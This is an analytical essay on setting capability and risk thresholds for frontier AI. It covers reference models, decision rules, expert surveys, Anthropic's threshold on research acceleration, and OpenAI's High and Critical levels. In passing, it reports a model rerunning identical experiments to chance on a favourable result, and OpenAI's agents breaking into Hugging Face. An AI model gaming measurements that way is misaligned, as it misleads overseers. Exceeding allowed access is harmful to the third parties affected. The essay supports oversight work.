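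Further discussion brings panelists closer together. In *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, a panel for the Korean medical licensing exam lowered its pass mark from 67.8% to 61.9% over five rounds, with little change in the last two. But agreement doesn't show that the final mark is right, and the first-round mark would have failed more candidates.

Specialists in testing mostly accept that a cutoff depends on a policy decision. Cizek and colleagues write that a panel's job is to translate that decision into a point on a scale, not to find a boundary that already exists. The panel usually only recommends a cutoff. For example, the board in charge of the NAEP lowered the recommended mathematics cutoffs by one standard error and left the reading cutoffs unchanged.

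One rule from professional licensing seems worth adopting for AI. The American testing standards of 1999 said that the pass mark for a professional license should depend on the skills the job requires, and that nobody should adjust it to control how many people pass. A panel setting a cutoff for AI may be tempted to make that kind of adjustment if it knows which commercial models would exceed the cutoff.

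### Comparison with a reference model

A developer whose models are well behind the best can avoid most of these difficulties. If a new model is less capable than older models that have been widely used without causing a catastrophe, it probably won't cause one either.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for such developers. A model counts as safe to develop and release, at least with respect to catastrophic risk, if it meets three conditions:

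- Its general benchmark scores are below those of the best models of early 2024.
- Its scores on tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research are substantially below those of both these models and human experts.
- It has had no special training on chemical or biological data.

If a model fails any of these conditions, the developer must test it more thoroughly and add safeguards that match any dangerous abilities the tests reveal.

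METR's template leaves the cutoffs blank and lists reference scores next to them. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, the reference scores are 57.4% for GPT-4o, 73.1% for o1-preview and 79% for a human expert. A cautious developer might write in 50%. The template gives no formula for how far below the reference scores to set the cutoff, so developers have to use their judgment.

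The template also distinguishes two scores rather than using a single cutoff. An "early warning threshold" is a score below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the dangerous ability. A "hazardous capability indicator" is the developer's best estimate of the score a model would get if it had that ability. When a model scores between the two, benchmarks can't determine whether it has the ability, and people have to look more closely.

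This method takes little effort and requires no theory of how harm occurs. But a safe reference model is evidence only that its own level of ability was tolerable. Danger might begin just above that level or far beyond it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of METR's reference models, has an ECI of 130, and Claude Fable 5.2 has 174. A cutoff near 130 would now catch too many models to help anyone decide which to examine first. The reference model may also have been safe partly because of safeguards that a new model could lack.

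Reference models can also serve as a standard for behavior. The industry consortium MLCommons compares each system's share of unsafe responses with a reference model's, and combines this comparison with an absolute cutoff. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) acknowledges that it isn't clear where to set absolute thresholds, because there is so little evidence about the safety of generative AI.

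### Comparison with people

Human performance is an attractive standard because people have some idea of what a trained biologist or a professional hacker can do. A developer can give experts the same test as the AI system and set the cutoff at the experts' average score, or below it to be careful.

A test covers only part of what experts do, so a model that beats biologists on questions about protocols might still be unable to guide someone through a failed experiment. Expert averages can also be low. On BioLP-Bench, a test of laboratory protocols, METR's template lists 38.4% for the average expert and 33% for o1. A model's score is hard to interpret when it matches that of experts who got most of the test wrong.

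An uplift study measures the danger more directly by testing how much a model helps people. In METR's version, people without expertise attempt harmless tasks that resemble steps toward a chemical or biological weapon, some with the model's help and some without. For example, novices might complete 10% of the tasks alone and 40% with the model, while experts complete 60%. A cutoff at expert level would not flag this model even though it makes novices four times as successful, but a cutoff based on uplift could. However, these studies are slower than benchmarks, and the developer still has to decide how much uplift is too much.

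### A line that moves with the best models

The cutoffs described so far all become outdated unless someone revises them. The one-year rule in *Frontier AI Auditing* avoids this. The Frontier Model Forum similarly defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

On the ECI, such a line would be about 14 points below the top score if progress continued at its recent rate. The top score is 174, so the line would be at around 160. If progress slowed to 4 points a year, the line would be only 4 points below the top, and very few systems would score above it. If the rate of progress doubled, the gap would be 28 points. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges this problem, and also that its definition misses specialized systems that are dangerous in one field but have low general scores. It suggests adding separate thresholds for particular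 risks, any one of which would be enough to bring a system into scope.

A stranger consequence is that a model leaves the scope once it is more than a year behind, even though its capabilities haven't changed. This makes sense if the danger comes from being ahead of society's defenses and a year is long enough for defenders to catch up. It makes much less sense for help with biological weapons, where a year-old model might be just as useful to a terrorist.

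The moving cutoff is probably best for deciding whom to audit. It directs scarce auditors to the companies where new abilities are likely to appear first, and nobody has to predict which score will be dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions, which would reduce needless audits.

### The decision rule

Once one of these methods has produced an estimate of how likely a model with a given score is to be dangerous, choosing a cutoff requires comparing the burden of a review with the harm that could result from failing to review a dangerous model.

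Let *p*(*s*) be the probability that a model with score *s* has the dangerous ability, *R* the cost of a review and *M* the cost of a miss. If nobody reviews the model, the expected cost is *p*(*s*) × *M*. If somebody does, and the review averts the harm, the cost is *R*. A review is therefore worthwhile when

*p*(*s*) > *R* / *M*

For an invented example, take a scale like the ECI and let the probability of danger be

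*p*(*s*) = σ(0.4 × (*s* − 180))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI's formula. A model with a score of 180 has a 50% chance of being dangerous. At 174 the chance is about 8%, and at 169 it is about 1%.

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a review, review is worthwhile once the probability exceeds 1/50, or 2%, which the curve reaches at a score of about 170.3. If a miss is 500 times as bad, the required probability drops to 0.2% and the cutoff to about 164.5. A model scoring 169 would be reviewed only under the lower cutoff.

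The two cutoffs are 5.8 points apart, or five months of progress at 14 points a year. Two people could agree on every fact about the models and still choose different cutoffs, because the gap comes entirely from how bad they think a miss would be. Koessler and colleagues list the value judgments behind such a choice: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of safety measures, and how to deal with uncertainty about all of these.

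Most reviews near either cutoff would be false alarms. At 170.3, 49 out of 50 models would be harmless. This would not justify raising the cutoff, because the rule allows 49 unnecessary reviews to prevent one miss.

The rule also works in reverse, so a cutoff chosen by another method still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a review. On this curve, a cutoff of 180 would imply that a miss is only twice as bad as a review, and the moving line at 160 would imply that it is about 3,000 times as bad. Some people find it distasteful to state such a ratio, but stating it at least lets others object.

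One doubtful assumption is the shape of the curve, since no one has data on how often models at a given score turn out to be dangerous. If the 0.4 in the formula were 0.2, meaning the score was a weaker guide to danger, the cutoffs would fall to about 160.5 and 148.9. Knowing less about where danger begins is therefore a reason to start reviewing at a lower score, at least when missing a dangerous model would do great harm.

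The other assumption is that a review always averts the harm. If it did so only half the time, it would be worth half as much, and the cutoff for a ratio of 50 would rise from 170.3 to about 172.1. It would be better to improve poor reviews, or to require something stronger for the most dangerous abilities, than to raise the cutoff and hold fewer reviews.

### Safety margins and testing intervals

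The decision rule gives the score at which a review becomes worthwhile, but nobody measures scores continuously. A model might score 168, below the cutoff of 170.3, and the developer might have a version that would score 175 before the next test. That version could be a new model or the same one with better tools and further training.

A safety margin lowers the cutoff by as much as scores are likely to rise between tests. With tests every six months and progress of 14 points a year, the margin is 7 points. The table below shows the resulting cutoffs for the invented example.

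| Time between tests | Margin | Cutoff if a miss costs 50 reviews | Cutoff if a miss costs 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous testing | 0 | 170.3 | 164.5 |
| One month | 1.2 | 169.1 | 163.3 |
| Three months | 3.5 | 166.8 | 161.0 |
| Six months | 7 | 163.3 | 157.5 |
| One year | 14 | 156.3 | 150.5 |

Testing more often lets a developer keep a higher cutoff and avoid some early reviews. In this example, moving from yearly to quarterly tests raises the cutoff by 10.5 points. The extra tests may well be worth the expense, since most of the work of running a benchmark is easy to automate.

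These margins assume steady progress. If the rate doubled to 28 points a year, scores would rise by 14 points in six months, and a margin of 7 would cover only half of that. A margin based on the average rate is also too small whenever one model jumps ahead of the trend, as Fable 5.2 did. The margin also needs to be larger to allow for errors in the score itself.

Under METR's template, once a developer's models have crossed the first set of cutoffs, the developer must run the full evaluation on any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The developer must also repeat the evaluation at least every six months to catch improvements made after training. Before it trains a larger model, it must argue in writing that the model won't cross a threshold for which it lacks safeguards,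 and a third party must approve the argument.

### What experts think

The most detailed evidence on expert opinion comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Of the 379 people invited, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, 166 took part in September and October 2024. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though many skipped some. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

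The survey had no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea, so its results can't show how many experts would prefer another approach. It also predates the first models that came close to their developers' thresholds.

The respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They disagreed that companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43) and favored having panels of different stakeholders set them (1.08). They also wanted developers to check whether a system has crossed a threshold before release (1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and whenever a new version comes out (1.30).

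They were much less sure how to choose the level. The table gives their average support for several ways to justify a threshold.

| Basis for the threshold | Type of threshold | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| Models of how harm would occur | Capability | 1.05 |
| Studies of how much a model helps people | Capability | 0.61 |
| An accepted level of risk | Capability | 0.54 |
| Expert opinion | Risk | 0.63 |
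| Thresholds in other industries | Risk | 0.61 |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Risk | 0.59 |
| Risks people accept in everyday life | Risk | −0.02 |

The experts surveyed supported working out how harm would occur about twice as strongly as tying the result to an accepted level of risk. Koessler and colleagues' method requires both. Many experts apparently like the analysis but hesitate to let a risk estimate determine the outcome. Respondents were also neutral (0.00) on whether crossing a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule such as a ban on release. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to the unreliability of risk estimates.

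The idea that a threshold should be a number or a range of numbers got only moderate support (0.62), and 32% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. Respondents disagreed most over whether to define some thresholds by training compute, and almost as much over whether capability thresholds should determine when a developer pauses its work.

Private-sector respondents, about a fifth of the sample, differed from the others in several ways. They slightly opposed basing capability thresholds on an accepted level of risk (−0.08), while the others favored it (0.70). They supported telling an independent public body when a threshold is crossed, but less strongly (0.50, compared with 1.33 for the others). They opposed separate thresholds for models whose weights are openly available (−0.42, compared with 0.52). They also worried less about the limits of current capability tests (0.67, compared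 with 1.46), although companies run most of those tests themselves.

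## Anthropic's threshold for the speed of AI progress

The main documented case of a composite score informing a real threshold decision comes from Anthropic. The threshold is based on how fast AI is improving, unlike the cutoffs described so far, which are based on a model's capabilities.

Anthropic worries that AI could speed up AI research, producing better AI that speeds up the research further. Other dangerous abilities could then arrive before anyone had prepared for them. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical document released with the model in April 2026, Anthropic explains that the threshold should trigger early in this feedback loop, before progress becomes extremely fast.

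### Two ways to cross the threshold

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, either of two developments counts as a crossing:

- Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that are probably related to automated research.

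For the acceleration to count, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the doubling, so that even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

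Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows 9-fold. A year at double speed would multiply effective scale by 9 × 9 = 81, not by 18. On a linear scale such as the ECI, a gain of 14 points a year would become 28.

Doubling the rate of progress would take far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic expects research to yield diminishing returns, and its researchers also need compute to test their ideas.

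### How the wording changed

The threshold has changed twice since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

| Version | Effective date in 2026 | Test for dramatic acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | February 24 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2 | Progress is double the rate expected without significant AI contributions, plausibly because of automated research |
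| 3.2 and 3.3 | April 29 and May 26 | Same as in 3.1 |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Progress must also be double the fastest extended rate observed without significant AI contributions |

Readers pointed out that the test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) could refer either to overall AI capabilities or to the productivity of researchers. Anthropic explained in its update notes that it meant capabilities. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) made this explicit, added the option of replacing the research staff, and dropped the fixed baseline of 2018–2024.

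How much progress appears to have sped up depends heavily on the baseline. By 2025, progress on Epoch AI's index was already more than twice as fast as it had been before reasoning models, although nobody attributes that speedup to automated research.

Version 3.4 excludes cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown, because Anthropic reasons that the trend may then continue instead of accelerating. Suppose progress has been running at 14 points a year and would now slow to 7 without AI assistance, but AI keeps it at 14. Under version 3.1, this counts as a doubling of the rate expected without AI. It doesn't count under version 3.4, because progress would also have to reach 28 points a year, double its earlier rate.

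This makes sense if the concern is a runaway loop, but it means AI could account for half of all progress without triggering this part of the threshold. The example also weakens Anthropic's argument in the Mythos Preview system card that if overall progress has not accelerated, the company can be reasonably sure that AI has not accelerated it.

The change, which made the threshold harder to cross, came one week before July 15, the date of the models that METR later judged might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic notes in the policy that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

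### Two lines and a breakpoint

Anthropic measures the speed of progress with its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The AECI uses the same statistical method as Epoch AI but adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few models and tests link the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't comparable to Epoch AI's.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Take each Claude model's highest score across its settings.
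2. Leave out models that did not set a new record for the company.
3. Pick an earlier model as the breakpoint, and fit one straight line to the scores before it and another to those after it.
4. Divide the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one.

A ratio of 1 means the speed has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic calculated the ratio with each of the three preceding models as the breakpoint. The table gives the figures from the system card's chart, as transcribed in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method.

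| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |

If the cutoff were a ratio of 2, the outcome would depend on the choice of breakpoint. The ratio is far above 2 with the break at Opus 4.6, below 2 with the break at Opus 4.5, and exactly 2 with the break at Sonnet 4.5. An analyst could pick the breakpoint that gave the answer they wanted, though Anthropic published the results for all three.

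The earlier slope is nearly the same in every row, so the disagreement comes almost entirely from the later one. Mythos Preview appeared two months after Opus 4.6, and a 3-point error in its score would change a slope measured over two months by about 18 points a year, which is more than the earlier slope. Version 3.4 requires at least three model generations for the historical baseline but sets no minimum for the recent period, so a single model could still produce a very high ratio.

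*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of the jump, notes that Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. Opus 4.7 does not affect the ratio, because it scored below Mythos Preview and the method only includes record-setting models. This is reasonable for tracking the best model, but the ratio therefore reflects a sudden jump and not the return to trend right after it.

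To test how robust the upward bend was, Anthropic recalculated the scores 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. It repeated the analysis for earlier release dates, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. The bend remained, but its size varied significantly. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, partly because most were too easy for Mythos Preview.

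The ratio depends on whether a point is equally hard to gain everywhere on the scale, but not on the scale's zero or unit, since doubling every score would double both slopes. If only the top of the scale were stretched by a third, steady progress of 15 points a year would look like 20 there, and the ratio would be 1.33 without any acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found this kind of distortion in METR's time horizons, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

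### Why Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but concluded that AI had not doubled it. It gave four reasons:

- The people behind the advances it could identify said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public.
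- The slope reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, which earlier models could have assisted but Mythos Preview could not.
- Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall rate of progress.
- Early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own turned out to be exaggerated when Anthropic looked into them.

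The third reason depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' productivity. Anthropic estimated that doubling the speed of progress would take a roughly 40-fold uplift in productivity, about ten times the uplift it observed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* contrasts this with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75.

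A simple formula shows how far apart these views are. Suppose

speed of progress = (productivity uplift)<sup>*e*</sup>

where *e* measures how strongly progress responds to productivity. Anthropic's estimate implies that *e* is about 0.19, and Greenblatt's implies about 0.40. With Anthropic's value, a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by only about 1.3 times. With Greenblatt's, an uplift of 5.6 is enough to double it. Staff surveys can't settle which value is right, and the survey was itself an informal poll.

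The most important factor in the decision was that Anthropic had used Mythos Preview extensively, and the model didn't seem close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. The official in charge of the policy made this judgment after talking to employees and observing their work. In one example, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of which repeated identical code to try to get a favorable measurement by chance. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools.

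Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Formal tests couldn't support this judgment, because the model had exceeded the human performance levels on nearly all of Anthropic's research tasks. In an outside test, it rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine learning result, compared with two for Opus 4.6.

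The composite score therefore raised the question but didn't decide it, which may have been the right way to use such an uncertain number. But the deciding evidence came from confidential interviews and one official's impressions, which outsiders cannot check.

### The August risk report

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. METR (2026) reviewed the February report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found its evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could automate all of it.

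According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), by August the public version of Anthropic's new report acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

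METR has a good point. On a scale where normal progress is 15 points a year, the difference between accelerations of 1.97x and 2x is less than half a point a year. No composite score is accurate enough to detect a difference that small. When an estimate is this close to a cutoff, reporting only which side it falls on makes it seem more precise than it is.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold at the time.

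### METR's estimate of the acceleration

On the same day, METR published a larger study of Anthropic's progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR received no compensation from Anthropic except free use of its models for the work.

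METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have clear goals and answers that are easy to check. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

| AECI analysis | Acceleration since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
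| Range across alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure with other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The main estimate also depends on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of speed, but that the internal models' scores rule this out. Outsiders who track only released models could therefore notice an acceleration months late.

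METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

These conclusions are hard to judge from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers speed up. This is a legitimate concern for a threshold meant to guard against rapid progress. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR on the cause of the acceleration, which the policy treats as essential.

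### Other explanations for the bend

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that was still active when METR published its study, suggests a cause that has little to do with AI assistance. The speed-up across the industry in 2024 was mainly a speed-up at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models that year. Anthropic's progress did not bend until late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled. Perhaps Anthropic was simply late to benefit from large-scale training in reasoning.

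This would explain why each company seems to have sped up once, by about the same factor, and why Anthropic's progress looks less unusual when METR includes other developers. METR's finding about compute does not rule this out, because a better training method can speed up progress without faster growth in compute. If Anthropic was catching up on reasoning, its slope should stay near its new level, whereas a feedback loop should make it even steeper.

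dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. That would still be a considerable acceleration, but not a doubling. With so few models, the scores alone can't distinguish well between a steeper line and a jump followed by a moderately steeper line.

### Had Anthropic crossed?

METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded from the study and the policy that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Her conclusion depends on which rate of progress counts as normal.

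METR's headline estimate compares current progress with past progress. The policy also requires a comparison with the progress Anthropic would expect now without AI assistance. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. The current rate would then be about 1.7 times the rate without AI (2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.67), which is short of a doubling. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, total progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before to double the rate expected without AI. That is still within METR's range of uncertainty. If Anthropic instead expected progress without AI to continue at the old rate, doubling the old rate would be enough.

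Anthropic also does not specify in the policy whether it means progress in its own models or across the whole field. METR's estimates are 1.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 for the field.

On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The announcement was in its amended S-1, a document companies file with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because an expected doubling is enough to meet the threshold.

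In April, one reason Anthropic gave for not counting the bend against Mythos Preview was that the slope measured past progress, while the threshold concerned future progress. In November, Anthropic declared the threshold crossed based on the progress it expected. The two decisions are consistent if its expectations changed in between, but outsiders can't check a company's expectations as they could a published score. Still, declaring a crossing too early is safer than missing one, which could leave Anthropic without adequate safeguards as progress accelerates.

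### Speed or level

Like the moving line in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a speed threshold has the advantage that nobody needs to know which score is dangerous. Anthropic only has to compare its progress with its own past. Unlike the moving line, Anthropic's cutoff doesn't rise as AI speeds up the research, because the historical baseline excludes periods with significant AI assistance.

The disadvantage of this threshold is that a model can become very dangerous without progress accelerating. At a steady 14 points a year, the highest ECI score would go from 174 to 216 in three years without the rate ever doubling. A threshold for speed can't replace one for biological weapons or hacking, because those dangers depend on what a model can do, not on how quickly the developer built it.

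The speed of progress is also harder to measure than the level of capability, because it is calculated from several scores, each with its own error. Suppose that progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year and that each new score could be off by 3 points. The scores would take more than two months to rise 3 points above the old trend, and in that time the company would make almost five months of progress at the old rate. Distinguishing a 1.9-fold acceleration from a 2.1-fold one would take about a year. Waiting for clear evidence of a doubling could therefore defeat the purpose of an early warning.

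Relying on expectations avoids the delay but makes the decision more subjective. One compromise would be to choose the breakpoint rule and the baseline before each new model's results are known, and to start a review when the ratio reaches, say, 1.5. The policy allows for this, since Anthropic writes that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible.

Anthropic could also give some teams a new model and others older ones, to test directly how much the new model speeds up research. This would measure the new model's contribution before it shows up in the scores of later models. But the test would cover only individual projects, so Anthropic would still have to estimate how much faster overall progress becomes when projects speed up. Its estimate of that number differs from Greenblatt's by a factor of two.

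## Cutoffs in other company policies and in government rules

Anthropic's threshold for the speed of progress is unusual. Most other companies base their thresholds on what a model can do, while lawmakers in Europe and California start from training compute. The US government has a classified test of hacking ability with a secret cutoff.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability. A High model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A Critical model could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

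| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and executes novel attacks given only a goal |
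| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

For the High threshold in biology and chemistry, OpenAI compares what a novice could do with the model to what the same person could do with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the previous year's models, each might add only a little, and models could become very dangerous over time without any one of them crossing the threshold. Meta's test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario could have the same problem, depending on which existing tools Meta includes in the comparison.

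The safeguards that OpenAI requires when a model crosses a threshold are less fixed than the thresholds themselves. If another developer releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly and stays more protective than the other developer.

OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, even if it never plans to release the model, partly because such a model might attack OpenAI's own infrastructure. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, its policy is to "halt further development". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Outside experts can contribute evidence but have no vote.

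### The first models rated Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. With Astra, it began taking precautions for a Critical model on August 7, more than three weeks before it confirmed that Astra had crossed that threshold. Acting before confirmation works like a safety margin, because precautions begin before anyone has shown that the model has the ability.

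OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. It had already paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, was still on hold on August 18. OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28 and released Astra six days later.

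It is hard to tell whether this amounted to the halt that the policy requires. The 2025 policy sets no standard for Critical safeguards and only requires OpenAI to stop until one exists. OpenAI therefore had to work out the conditions for continuing when it already had a model that needed them, which loses part of the benefit of setting a threshold early. In OpenAI's favor, it reported the possible crossing within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule one out, and the new security requirements delayed its research at considerable cost. It also announced in August that it would revise the policy.

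On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security researchers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. OpenAI rates it Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The rating was expected because Astra was already rated Critical.

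The model developed working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same research setup. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%.

A cutoff on ExploitGym would have to lie between those two scores to reproduce the ratings, but the result gives little indication of where in that range it should be. Few people would guess from a score of 48.5% that the model had the highest possible rating, especially since Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench.

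The rating doesn't determine who can use a model. Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are both rated Critical, but they differ in which requests they will carry out. OpenAI released Astra broadly, with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities, but initially offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers in Daybreak Red, OpenAI's program for advanced security work.

This difference is clearer in the previous generation of models. In tests reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6 Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work and GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.5%, but OpenAI rated both High. A capability rating measures how much damage a model could do if its refusals failed, so it makes sense not to lower the rating for a model that usually refuses.

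### The threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. It rated Astra High for self-improvement and Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Both are rated Critical for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, a High rating for self-improvement requires only a High standard of security, and a High rating for cybersecurity already requires the same standard. The self-improvement rating therefore adds almost nothing to what OpenAI must do with Astra.

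OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists dedicated evaluations for the High level of self-improvement. Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) has a section on an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index", apparently OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's AECI. A composite score like this could help track acceleration, but the 2025 definition of Critical does not mention one.

A model can meet that definition in either of two ways. OpenAI calls a superhuman research-scientist agent the leading indicator, because it should appear before progress speeds up. The lagging indicator is the speedup itself, where, for example, an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take only four weeks, and progress would stay that fast for several months.

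*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical threshold comes too late, that OpenAI alone decides whether a model has crossed it, and that nobody can measure it. The essay estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the threshold's lagging indicator is met.

If "several months" means six, progress at five times the normal speed would add two and a half years' worth of progress in that time, and the period of acceleration beforehand would add more. At a normal rate of 14 ECI points a year, the six months alone would add 35 points, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and Claude Fable 5. Under a twofold threshold like Anthropic's, six months would add 14 points. Anthropic can also declare a crossing before the acceleration happens.

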